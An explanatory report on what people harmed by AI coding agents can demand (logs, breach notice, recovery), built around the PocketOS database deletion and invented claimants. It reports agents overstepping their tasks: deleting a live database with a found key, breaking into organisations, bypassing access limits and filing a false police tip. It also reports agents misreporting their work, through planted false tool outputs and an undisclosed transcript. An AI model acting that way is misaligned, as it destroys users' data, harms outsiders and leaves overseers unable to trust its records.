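# What users can demand after an AI agent causes harm

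## Who is harmed when an AI agent goes wrong, and what a reasonable demand is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, accounts and other computer systems. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a user's computer or on servers. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Anysphere's Cursor. Besides giving wrong answers, as a chatbot can, a coding agent can mistakenly erase a disk. People harmed this way tend to want the agent's records, notice of what happened, an explanation, and either repair or money.

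Most of the recorded harm involves no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 agent incidents, of which 72 caused harm in the wild rather than in researchers' demonstrations or vendors' tests, and 62 of those 72 involved no attack. Lost data was the most common harm, with 32 cases, compared with 10 each for leaked data and agents getting out of the environments meant to contain them. These are reported incidents, so the proportions partly reflect what people notice and choose to publish.

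Losses caused by AI agents are often permanent and often extend beyond the project the agent was working on. Of 207 incidents and exploits in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 42% affected something outside the project, such as system files or personal documents. Where the outcome was reported, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly unrecoverable. Such cases have continued with newer models. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (September 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

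### How a coding agent acts

A language model on its own can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the working cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness combines the user's request, any standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action through outside software, such as listing a folder, deleting a file or calling a web service. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead. A single request from the user can set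 off hundreds of tool calls, most of which the user never reads.

Every action therefore passes through the harness, which makes it the natural place to keep a record. It is also a natural place to stop bad actions, because the agent can run any command that the user could run from a terminal, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains. The agent saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. But the harness cannot reverse changes outside the user's machine, such as a deletion in a remote database.

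The harness can require the user's approval before it carries out a call. In the spring of 2026, Cursor required approval by default for every terminal command. Users could turn this off, and the company warned that its allowlist, a list of commands that run without asking, was "not a security guarantee". Software has since largely replaced the user in approving commands. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company made automated review its recommended default on 29 May 2026. Where possible, commands now run in a sandbox, a sealed-off area with limited access to files and the network. A second, smaller model, called a classifier, checks most of the rest.

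Anthropic made a similar change to its individual and team plans on 14 August, and gave its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were probably laxer than an owner would be, because they worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. Still, when users approve 97% of prompts, an approval is weak evidence that anyone weighed the action. The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real oversteps from inside the company in an earlier test, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

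What an agent can do on somebody else's server depends on access keys. An access key, which programmers usually call a token, is a string of characters that a program sends to prove that it has permission. The server checks the key but cannot determine from it whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. Cursor's agent is allowed by default to read files outside the project folder without asking, so it can read a key stored almost anywhere on the disk. Cursor added a setting to restrict this on 1 October 2026.

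Most oversteps can be explained without malice. Anthropic describes "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent goes past what the user would allow in order to finish the task. It also describes honest mistakes about what an action will affect, as when an agent treats a shared resource as a test copy. In one example from the company's internal incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. Anthropic had documented the overeager pattern in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using in April 2026.

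### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. A Cursor agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. Most of the known detail comes from a long account that the founder, Jer Crane, published the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

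The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where developers try out changes, when its login details did not work. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. It needed an access key to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway's server deleted the volume, which held the live data, without requiring confirmation, and by Crane's count the deletion took nine seconds.

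The backups were lost too, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the original data. Railway's *Backups* describes a feature that let customers schedule daily, weekly or monthly copies. The most recent copy Crane could find outside that volume was three months old.

On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS went back to work using the old copy, which was missing three months of data.

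Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both him and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, putting the restoration at 30 minutes. Cooper was counting from when he and Crane got in touch. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* notes that the recovery came two days after the deletion.

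Accounts differ on how much of the data was recovered. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery in the remarks that reporters quoted, but didn't say whether it included every record. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents, and its machine-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists "significant data loss". That phrase fits Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery and which many retellings rely on. Railway had an interest in claiming a full recovery, but Crane thanked the company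 after criticising it in front of millions of readers, so the recovery was most likely full or nearly full. PocketOS and each rental firm had still lost the Saturday and spent hours on manual work.

Abdelwahab said Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't scheduled any. The agent's command had used an old route into the system that made backups look unavailable on screen. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours before they became final, but the API carried them out immediately. He said Railway has now added the same 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

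Crane and Railway disagree about whether the key's access could have been more limited. Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited to particular operations and that each was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed, including keys for a single project, but conceded that the steps for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious. Both accounts can be true, since a key for one project could still have done more than edit domains. How much blame falls on a founder who left such a key on a disk is a question for negligence law.

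Crane also does not say which approval setting was on in Cursor, so an outsider cannot tell whether the command ran automatically or someone approved it. He did publish the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This text was written after the deletion and is weak evidence of how it happened. As Live Science points out, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and they tend to say what the user seems to want.

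### The chain of companies

Several companies stood between the model and the drivers at the rental counter. Anthropic, the model developer, trained Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere, the tool maker, sells the agent built on the model, and it controlled the harness, the approval prompts and part of the standing instructions. Railway, the host, decided what a key could do, how fast a deletion took effect and where the backups lived. PocketOS, the firm using the agent, chose the task and the settings, and had the key on its disk. Its customers, the rental firms, controlled nothing technical.

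*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes agent failures as system failures, in which a model's behaviour combines with keys, tool access and delegated authority. PocketOS fits this description, because a narrower key, a 48-hour delay on the API, a backup stored elsewhere or a model that stopped to ask would each have reduced the episode to a nuisance. This means there are several places to prevent such harm, but it also makes a claim harder, because every company in the chain can, with some justification, blame another.

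The chain can be longer or shorter. Cursor's reviewing classifier currently runs on a Google model and falls back to an Anthropic one, so a second model developer may help decide whether a command runs. Railway is a customer of Google Cloud, which took it offline on 20 May 2026 by blocking its account, according to an update to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). But with Claude Code, the model developer and the tool maker are the same company, and a user working only on a home computer has no host.

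Each party in the chain usually has contracts only with the parties next to it. The firm has one with the tool maker and another with the host, and its customers have one with the firm. But an agent can also harm parties who have no contract with the company that made or hosted it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists PocketOS as both a deployer of the system and a harmed party, and lists the rental firms only as harmed parties.

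### Four claimants

What a person can demand depends heavily on where they stand in this chain. The four claimants below are invented, with round figures, so that each body of law can be applied to the same losses. They are not tied to one country because American and European rules often treat the same facts differently.

| Claimant | Position | What happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist | Pays the tool maker $20 a month | The agent deleted a folder of family photos | $900 for data recovery |
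| The firm | Pays the tool maker $2,400 a year | The agent deleted the firm's live database | $60,000 |
| The firm's customer | Has a contract with the firm only | The firm's system was down and its records were missing | $8,000 in bookings |
| The stranger | A company with no contract with anyone in the chain | Somebody else's agent got into its systems | $15,000 for an investigation |

All four have real counterparts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), for example, lists a case in which Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, allegedly deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop, a loss that is not mainly financial. The hobbyist's $900 is small next to the cost of a lawyer, but it equals 45 months of subscription fees.

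The firm resembles PocketOS and the company in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, where an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. The firm's loss is 25 times what it pays in a year, so if its contract limits the tool maker's liability to a year's fees, that would cover only 4% of the loss. The firm may also face a claim from its customer, who will look to it first for compensation.

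Like a car rental company on that Saturday, the firm's customer never chose to use an AI agent and may not have known that one was involved.

The stranger's case is the least familiar. In November 2026, Waqas reported in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* that an engineer at Railway, the same host, had tested AI agents on a competitor called Primcloud. Primcloud's founder said the agents had looked for customer secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost. A company in that position still has to investigate what the agents reached before it can tell its customers that they are safe, and the stranger's $15,000 is the cost of that investigation.

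### Three grades of demand

Some demands are enforceable rights, which come from legislation or from the general law that courts apply. If the company refuses such a demand, a court or regulator can compel it to comply, even if the company never agreed to anything beforehand. Some of these rights apply even when a contract tries to exclude them.

A contractual promise binds a company because the company agreed to it. If the company breaks the promise, the claimant can sue, but as a rule only if they are a party to the contract. The claim is also subject to the contract's other terms, which the company normally writes and which may limit how much it has to pay. A stranger harmed by the agent has no contract with the company and so cannot sue on this basis.

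An emerging practice is something some companies do although no law or contract obliges them to. If the company refuses, the claimant can complain in public or take their business elsewhere. That can work, but unevenly, as Railway's conduct in April 2026 illustrates. About eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, whether Railway still had a copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions from the dashboard. Yet Abdelwahab later said that disaster backups exist for every customer. Crane, whose post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, got his data back. Two cases cannot prove that publicity caused the different outcome,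 and Railway may have learned only during the PocketOS recovery what its backups could do. But they do show that PocketOS got its data back through a practice, since Railway's documentation would have supported giving Crane the same answer as the other customer.

Each grade applies to one claimant's demand against one company. The firm may have a contractual promise of support from its host, while its customer, harmed by the same deletion, has none. Grades also change, since a practice can become a contract term once large buyers insist on it, and a court deciding what a careful company would have done may look at what its competitors already do. This is the main reason to take emerging practices seriously even though nobody can enforce them yet.

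Some things that a company has done for one person would be unreasonable to demand of every company. Three considerations determine which demands are reasonable.

The first is need, meaning whether the answer would let the claimant do something they otherwise cannot, such as restore data, stop further damage or decide whether to bring a claim. Crane needed to know within hours whether the data was recoverable so he could decide whether to spend his Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand. Curiosity about how a model works is understandable, but it is a weaker ground.

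Whether a demand is reasonable also depends on its cost. Copying a file that the harness has already written costs almost nothing, but a week of an engineer's time costs far more than a $20-a-month subscriber will ever pay. A company that had to provide that for everyone would raise its prices or stop selling to hobbyists. Meeting a demand can also harm other people, when the records contain their private data or a company's trade secrets.

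A demand is also stronger when the company has the facts and the claimant has no other way to get them. Crane already had the agent's conversation, but only Railway could know about its off-site backups. A claimant who can open the record on their own computer has much less reason to ask the company for it.

The question "can you recover our data, yes or no?" does well on all three counts, and a company that takes thirty hours to answer should at least be able to say what it is waiting for. A demand that Anthropic explain why its model chose to delete the data does worse. Users may need that explanation, but finding it would take research, and it is doubtful that anyone at the company already knows the answer.

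The considerations can also conflict, most sharply for the stranger. It urgently needs information because it cannot tell its own customers what the agent reached. Whoever ran the agent may have the full record of the session in a file on their computer, which would be easy to copy. But that file may also contain the other company's source code, access keys and employees' instructions, and the stranger is the only claimant to whom nobody in the chain has promised anything.

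## Access to the agent's logs

An AI agent's log is the time-stamped record of its inputs and outputs during a session. A harmed person should usually ask for it first. Without it, a company can only guess why a database was deleted, and nobody can tell whether a person or software allowed the command that deleted it.

### What a log contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an activity log as a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of the software around the model. In a coding agent's log, the instructions are what the user typed. The system prompt is standing text that the tool maker sends to the model before those instructions to tell it how to behave. The model version identifies which model answered, which matters because companies replace the model in a product without renaming the product. A tool call entry records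 the tool and its arguments, which specify what the call does, such as the path of the file to delete. The result is what the tool sent back. An approval entry records whether a person, a saved rule or a classifier let the call through. Reasoning text is what many models write to work through a task before they act.

The invented log below covers the deletion of the firm's database.

| Time | Entry | What it proves |
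|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Session opens, with the system prompt, the model version and automatic review switched on | Which model was running, and under which rules |
| 14:02:12 | Instruction from a developer: repair the failed login on the test site | The developer asked for a repair and did not mention deleting anything |
| 14:03:31 | Tool call: read an old settings file. Result: its contents, including an access key | Where the agent got the key |
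| 14:03:48 | Reasoning text: the volume is probably a leftover test copy | The model wrote this before it acted |
| 14:03:50 | Approval: the classifier allowed the next call | No person approved the command |
| 14:03:51 | Tool call: delete volume 71 at the host | The exact command and its target |
| 14:03:52 | Result: the host reports success | The host accepted the command |

The host's "success" line in the log does not prove that the data is beyond recovery, since Railway restored the PocketOS database. The log also doesn't show what volume 71 held. For that reason, Ezell and colleagues want companies to record a tool's state before and after the agent uses it.

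An approval entry in the log doesn't always show whether the user approved the action. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* lists the labels that Claude Code can attach to a decision. A single "yes" from the user has its own label. But if the user chose not to be asked again, later calls under that saved rule are labelled "config" in an ordinary interactive session. The same label covers calls allowed by company policy, by the classifier, or because the software treats the tool as safe. A deletion labelled "config" may therefore have been allowed because of a choice the user made weeks earlier, or without any action by the user. Recent versions also record the classifier's verdict and the approval mode, which narrows down the possible reasons.

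Clearer log entries make violations easier to prove. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), an automatic checker of agents' records caught 63.6% of the runs in which an agent had broken a rule. It caught 79.8% when the harness wrote approvals and other security details as separate entries.

The agent's written reasoning is the part of the log that comes closest to showing a motive. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* points out that ordinary security logs can show that a file changed, but the security team still has to work out why. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind the action. In the invented log, the remark about a test copy suggests an honest mistake but doesn't prove it.

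### Confessions and altered records

An agent's "confession", like the one Crane published, is text that the model generates after the event, not a record of it. The model may describe its earlier tool calls correctly if they are still in the conversation, but its explanation of why it made them may be wrong, especially when an angry user has asked which rules it broke.

*Working With Claude Code Transcripts* shows how much an agent's account can differ from the record. A blogger asked Claude to keep transcripts of their sessions, but Claude wrote only summaries and sometimes forgot to write anything. The harness had been saving a complete record, which Claude did not disclose even when the blogger asked repeatedly.

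Hua and colleagues conclude that an agent's own account is not enough evidence to decide a claim. The account can still help a claimant find the relevant entries in a long log, for example by naming a file or command to search for.

The log can be wrong too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found false tool outputs, planted by the agents, in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. A record that the agent cannot write to is safer. Claude Code keeps its transcripts unencrypted in the user's home folder, and according to Anthropic's *Claude directory*, file permissions are their only protection. An agent running with the user's permissions could therefore alter them, and one that wiped the home folder would also destroy its own log.

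Large customers can export copies of the logs to a system that the agent cannot reach, and Hua and colleagues propose signing each entry so that later changes can be detected. An easier check is to compare the harness's log with the host's. The host records the requests that reach its servers, regardless of what the agent writes to the user's disk. If both logs show the same command arriving in the same second, neither company can easily dispute it.

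### Who holds the records

The model nearly always runs on its developer's servers, even when the harness runs on a user's laptop, so more than one party may have a copy of the same text.

| Part of the log | Agent on the user's machine | Agent on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool calls and results | The user's disk, often with a temporary copy at the model developer | The provider |
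| Approvals | The user's disk | The provider |
| System prompt and model version | The harness sends or receives them, but may not save the full prompt | The provider |
| Reasoning text | The model developer; the user may get all, some or none of it | The provider or the model developer |
| The host's own record of the command | The host | The host |

Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default. The user can change that period or turn transcripts off. Sessions started in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork have no age limit unless someone sets one. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the standard period on the company's servers is also 30 days, but five years for consumers who let it train models on their data. Some business customers can have "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stores nothing. When Claude Code runs on the web, the whole session runs on machines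 Anthropic manages.

OpenAI's Codex also saves each session as a file on the user's machine. The file holds every prompt, response, tool call and approval decision, with the time of each, according to *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI offers Enterprise and education customers a separate export of prompts and responses, along with the user, time and model. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, those records are limited to 30 days and leave out sessions that sign in with an API key, as automated jobs commonly do.

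Access to the logs of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, depends on what the customer pays for and where the agent runs. VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* explains how individuals can export a conversation from the editor as a file, or copy it with its thinking steps and tool calls. The audit log that GitHub gives businesses covers the last 180 days but omits prompts that people send from their own machines. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a preview that gives some enterprise customers those prompts too. They can stream prompts, responses and tool calls to their own systems, or request records from the last 48 hours. A firm that relies on requests can't get the records from Friday afternoon if it only discovers on Monday what the agent did.

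With Cursor's cloud agents, by contrast, the difficulty is getting logs deleted. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer asked how to delete sessions that might hold customers' private data. The reply, on Cursor's behalf, was that the company stores the transcripts, that users can archive but not delete them, and that it had no date to share for setting a retention limit.

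Keeping less user data protects privacy but leaves less evidence when an agent causes harm. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company promised to delete everything it had collected. It also switched retention off by default, according to Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026). Users had good reason to want both changes, but a user who has lost the local log is now much less likely to get a copy from the company. SpaceXSI's *Security*, published under the company's later name, advises most customers against zero retention, partly because the company can never recover or produce content deleted under it.

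A log's usefulness can also depend on settings chosen before the incident. Claude Code can send records to a company's own monitoring system, but an administrator has to turn this on, and the exports hide prompts and command details by default. With those defaults, a firm could see when a terminal command ran and whether it succeeded, but not what the command was. The model's reasoning text stays hidden even if the firm chooses to export everything sent to and from the model.

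### Legal routes to a copy

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data is used. The first copy is free. The controller has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. Most of a hobbyist's session with an agent would probably count as personal data, including the instructions, the names of personal files and when the agent accessed or changed them.

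Two 2023 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support that reading. In *Pankki S*, the court held that a bank customer could learn when and why staff had looked up his data, though not normally who they were. In *FT v DW*, it held that a patient could get a free first copy of medical records even if the patient wanted them in order to sue the dentist. This use of the right may not last, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to let controllers refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data.

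Article 15 gives only limited access to an agent's logs. Only living people can use it, so the firm, its customer and the stranger cannot use it as companies. It covers only the requester's own personal data, which excludes the system prompt and most of a server's settings. When a business buys the agent, the business is usually the controller, and the tool maker processes data on its behalf. A driver whose booking disappeared would therefore have to ask the rental company, not Anysphere or Anthropic. A company may take a month to answer, and many of these records last only 30 days, so the requester should send the request at once and ask the company to suspend deletion.

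The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers agent logs only in marginal cases. Its best-known rules give users the data from connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, and from "related services", meaning software that a product needs to work or that adds to its functions. That definition fits an app that controls a washing machine much better than it fits a coding agent, though someone could argue that the agent adds to the functions of a laptop.

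The Act's rules on leaving a cloud provider are more promising. A departing customer can take its "exportable data", which covers the inputs, outputs and metadata generated by its use of the service, except the provider's trade secrets. If an agent runs on the provider's servers and counts as a cloud service, as much software sold over the internet does, its session logs probably fall within that definition. But only customers who are switching supplier or moving the work in-house have this right, and the contract can require up to two months' notice, so the right is poorly suited to investigating a deletion soon after it happens.

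In a United States civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders, as long as the burden is proportionate to what is at stake. A company that should expect a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records, and a judge can penalise it for losing them. A written demand to preserve the logs is therefore worth sending on the first day, even for someone who may never sue. English courts can sometimes order disclosure before a claim begins, while German procedure has no comparable general exchange of documents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets courts order disclosure in claims over defective products. The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which exclude most coding agents.

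The remaining route to the logs is the contract, which helps the largest buyers most. OpenAI and GitHub include log exports in particular plans. A buyer with bargaining power can also ask for longer storage or for help after an incident, but someone paying $20 a month accepts the standard terms.

### Objections to handing over logs

A log can contain a lot of information unrelated to the claimant. Claude Code's transcripts record whatever passes through a tool, including file contents and any password that a command prints. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping fuller ones for investigators who ask. Redaction can work on a large scale. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge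 upheld the order in January 2026 over OpenAI's privacy objections.

Automatic redaction misses things, though, and VS Code's documentation tells users not to rely on it to remove every secret. An extract is often safer than a redacted copy of the whole log. To establish what happened to the firm's database, a claimant needs the approval, the deletion command and the result, perhaps five lines out of thousands. But whoever picks the lines can leave out one that is unfavorable to them.

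Access keys are the easiest part of the security objection to answer. A leaked key stops working once its owner cancels it, so the owner can replace every logged key before handing over the log. A claimant should not get a working key anyway. It is harder to address the concern that logs would help attackers by revealing which commands a classifier lets through. A company could reasonably withhold the classifier's rules and still disclose that the classifier allowed a particular call.

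Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding some parts of a log than others. The arguments of a deletion command are unlikely to be a trade secret. System prompts might be, but SpaceXAI published Grok Build's along with its source code. Anthropic removes reasoning text from exports, while the logs of Copilot's cloud agent display what GitHub's *Manage and track agents* calls its "internal reasoning". A company that hides its model's reasoning may fear that competitors would train on it, which is a fair concern about millions of transcripts but a weak one about a single session.

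Where a dispute does depend on protected material, a neutral expert could read the full log and answer an agreed question, such as whether the system prompt told the agent to ask before deleting. European law already has a similar procedure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that cites trade secrets in response to an access request must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much to release. Hiring an expert would make sense for the firm's $60,000 loss, but the fee could easily exceed the hobbyist's $900 loss.

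### The four claimants and the log

The hobbyist probably has the log already. If the agent ran on the hobbyist's own computer, it makes sense to copy the transcript to another disk before the software deletes it or someone asks the agent to clean up files. If it ran on the tool maker's servers, an EU resident can use Article 15 of the GDPR to request their data without a lawyer. California's privacy law gives residents a similar right against larger companies, but both rights cover only data the company has kept.

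For the firm, the missing records are more likely to be the host's. Its developer's machine holds a record of what the agent did, but only the host can show when the command arrived, which key it carried and whether a copy of the data survives. Unless the contract promises those records, the firm must rely on the host to share them voluntarily until it sues, but a $60,000 loss is enough to make a demand for disclosure credible. The firm has a weaker claim to the tool maker's records, because the $2,400 a year it pays suggests a small-team plan without the enterprise exports.

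The firm's customer can get the logs only through the firm. A contract for booking software rarely mentions agent logs, and a dispute over $8,000 may end up in a small claims court, where disclosure is minimal. However, the customer needs only an extract of the session showing when the deletion happened and which of its records were in the volume. With that, it could rebuild its bookings and value its loss. The firm can supply the extract without exposing its source code, so a refusal would be hard to justify, but in most cases the customer could not compel the firm to hand it over.

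A harmed third party can start with its own server logs, which show when the requests arrived and from which address but may not show that an agent sent them. GitHub's *Agentic audit log events* describes entries that mark an action as an agent's and name both the session and the person who started it, but those entries go to the enterprise that owns the account. The third party's best option is therefore to ask whoever ran the agent for just the tool calls aimed at its own addresses between two stated times, with the results. The operator could find those records in minutes, but outside a lawsuit it has no duty to look. The third party should therefore also ask the operator to turn off automatic deletion, because Claude Code's default setting deletes the log file within a month.

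## Being told that the harm happened

A person can only ask for a log if they know that something has gone wrong. A firm will quickly notice if its live database disappears, but an outside company whose systems an agent has entered may never notice. Somebody has to tell that company about the intrusion before it can ask for records.

### Notice, reports and public statements

"Disclosure" can mean a notice, a report, or a public statement. A notice is a message telling an affected person that an agent harmed them, and how. A report goes to a regulator or another authority, often in confidence. A public statement, such as a blog post, is open to everyone but may not identify whose systems the agent reached.

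A notice lets the recipient repair the damage, and reports to an authority let it compare incidents across companies. Public statements can prompt other companies to check their own systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records two days later and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests.

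A company can make a public statement before it has notified everyone affected. Anthropic identified the three intrusions on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July, but it had reached only two of them when it published its account on 30 July. The account named none of the three, so the third could have read about its own break-in without recognising it. A company can also notify those affected without making a public statement, or file a confidential report and do neither.

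### Duties to report a breach or an incident

The closest thing to a general right to notice is in the GDPR, but it covers only personal data. The regulation defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The destruction can be accidental, so an agent that finds a stray access key and deletes a table of customers' names has very probably caused a breach, even if nobody outside the company saw the data. European regulators also count temporary losses, so restoring the data two days later would reduce the risk to people but would not undo the breach.

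Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, has to tell the controller about every breach. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A hospital losing its patients' records would probably meet that test, but a car rental firm losing a weekend's bookings probably would not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches too, and extending the deadline for those reports from 72 to 96 hours.

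Every American state has a breach notification law, but these laws mostly concern unauthorised access to or copying of sensitive details such as Social Security numbers. An agent that deletes a database without exposing its contents will not normally trigger these laws.

Two newer state laws deal with AI directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". These include death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control over a model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Even if no harm results, developers must report a model that deceives them to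 escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the harmed person hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33, controller | Personal data breach, unless unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority | No |
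| GDPR Article 33, processor | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay | The controller | Only if it is the controller |
| GDPR Article 34 | Breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people whose data it was | Yes |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
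| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |

California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a harmed person cannot get one by asking the state. Members of the public can send the state their own reports of critical safety incidents, but none of the four claimants' losses would qualify. The law's threshold is $1 billion, and the firm lost $60,000. The EU AI Act's serious-incident reports also go to authorities.

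The firm's customer had little claim to the log, but the GDPR may entitle it to be told about the breach. If the lost bookings contained drivers' names, the customer is normally the controller of that data and the firm is its processor. The firm must then notify the customer without undue delay, although Article 33 does not expressly require the firm to mention that an AI agent was involved.

The other three get less from these articles. The firm has to send notices itself and can expect them only from its own processors, such as its host. The hobbyist kept the photos on a home computer, so the tool maker was not storing them and owes no breach notice. If the agent reached personal data in the stranger's systems, the stranger may have to report a breach to the authority, but Articles 33 and 34 do not require whoever ran the agent to tell the stranger.

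### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions by Claude on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also submitted sensitive forms and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

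Anthropic found the cases in late September, according to a White House statement published in Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The company had been checking more of its records since the July break-ins. Before then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, as it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of August, it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Anthropic most likely found the October cases through this wider checking.

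In the best-documented case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Late on 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

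The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to detectives. In a public statement, the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

The police complaint covers two delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and another nine to tell the police. A deadline that runs from discovery, like the GDPR's 72 hours, would have required Anthropic to tell them by 1 October but would not have shortened the first delay. Anthropic may have spent some of the nine days checking related cases, but in July, when the incidents were more serious, it took only three days to contact the organisations.

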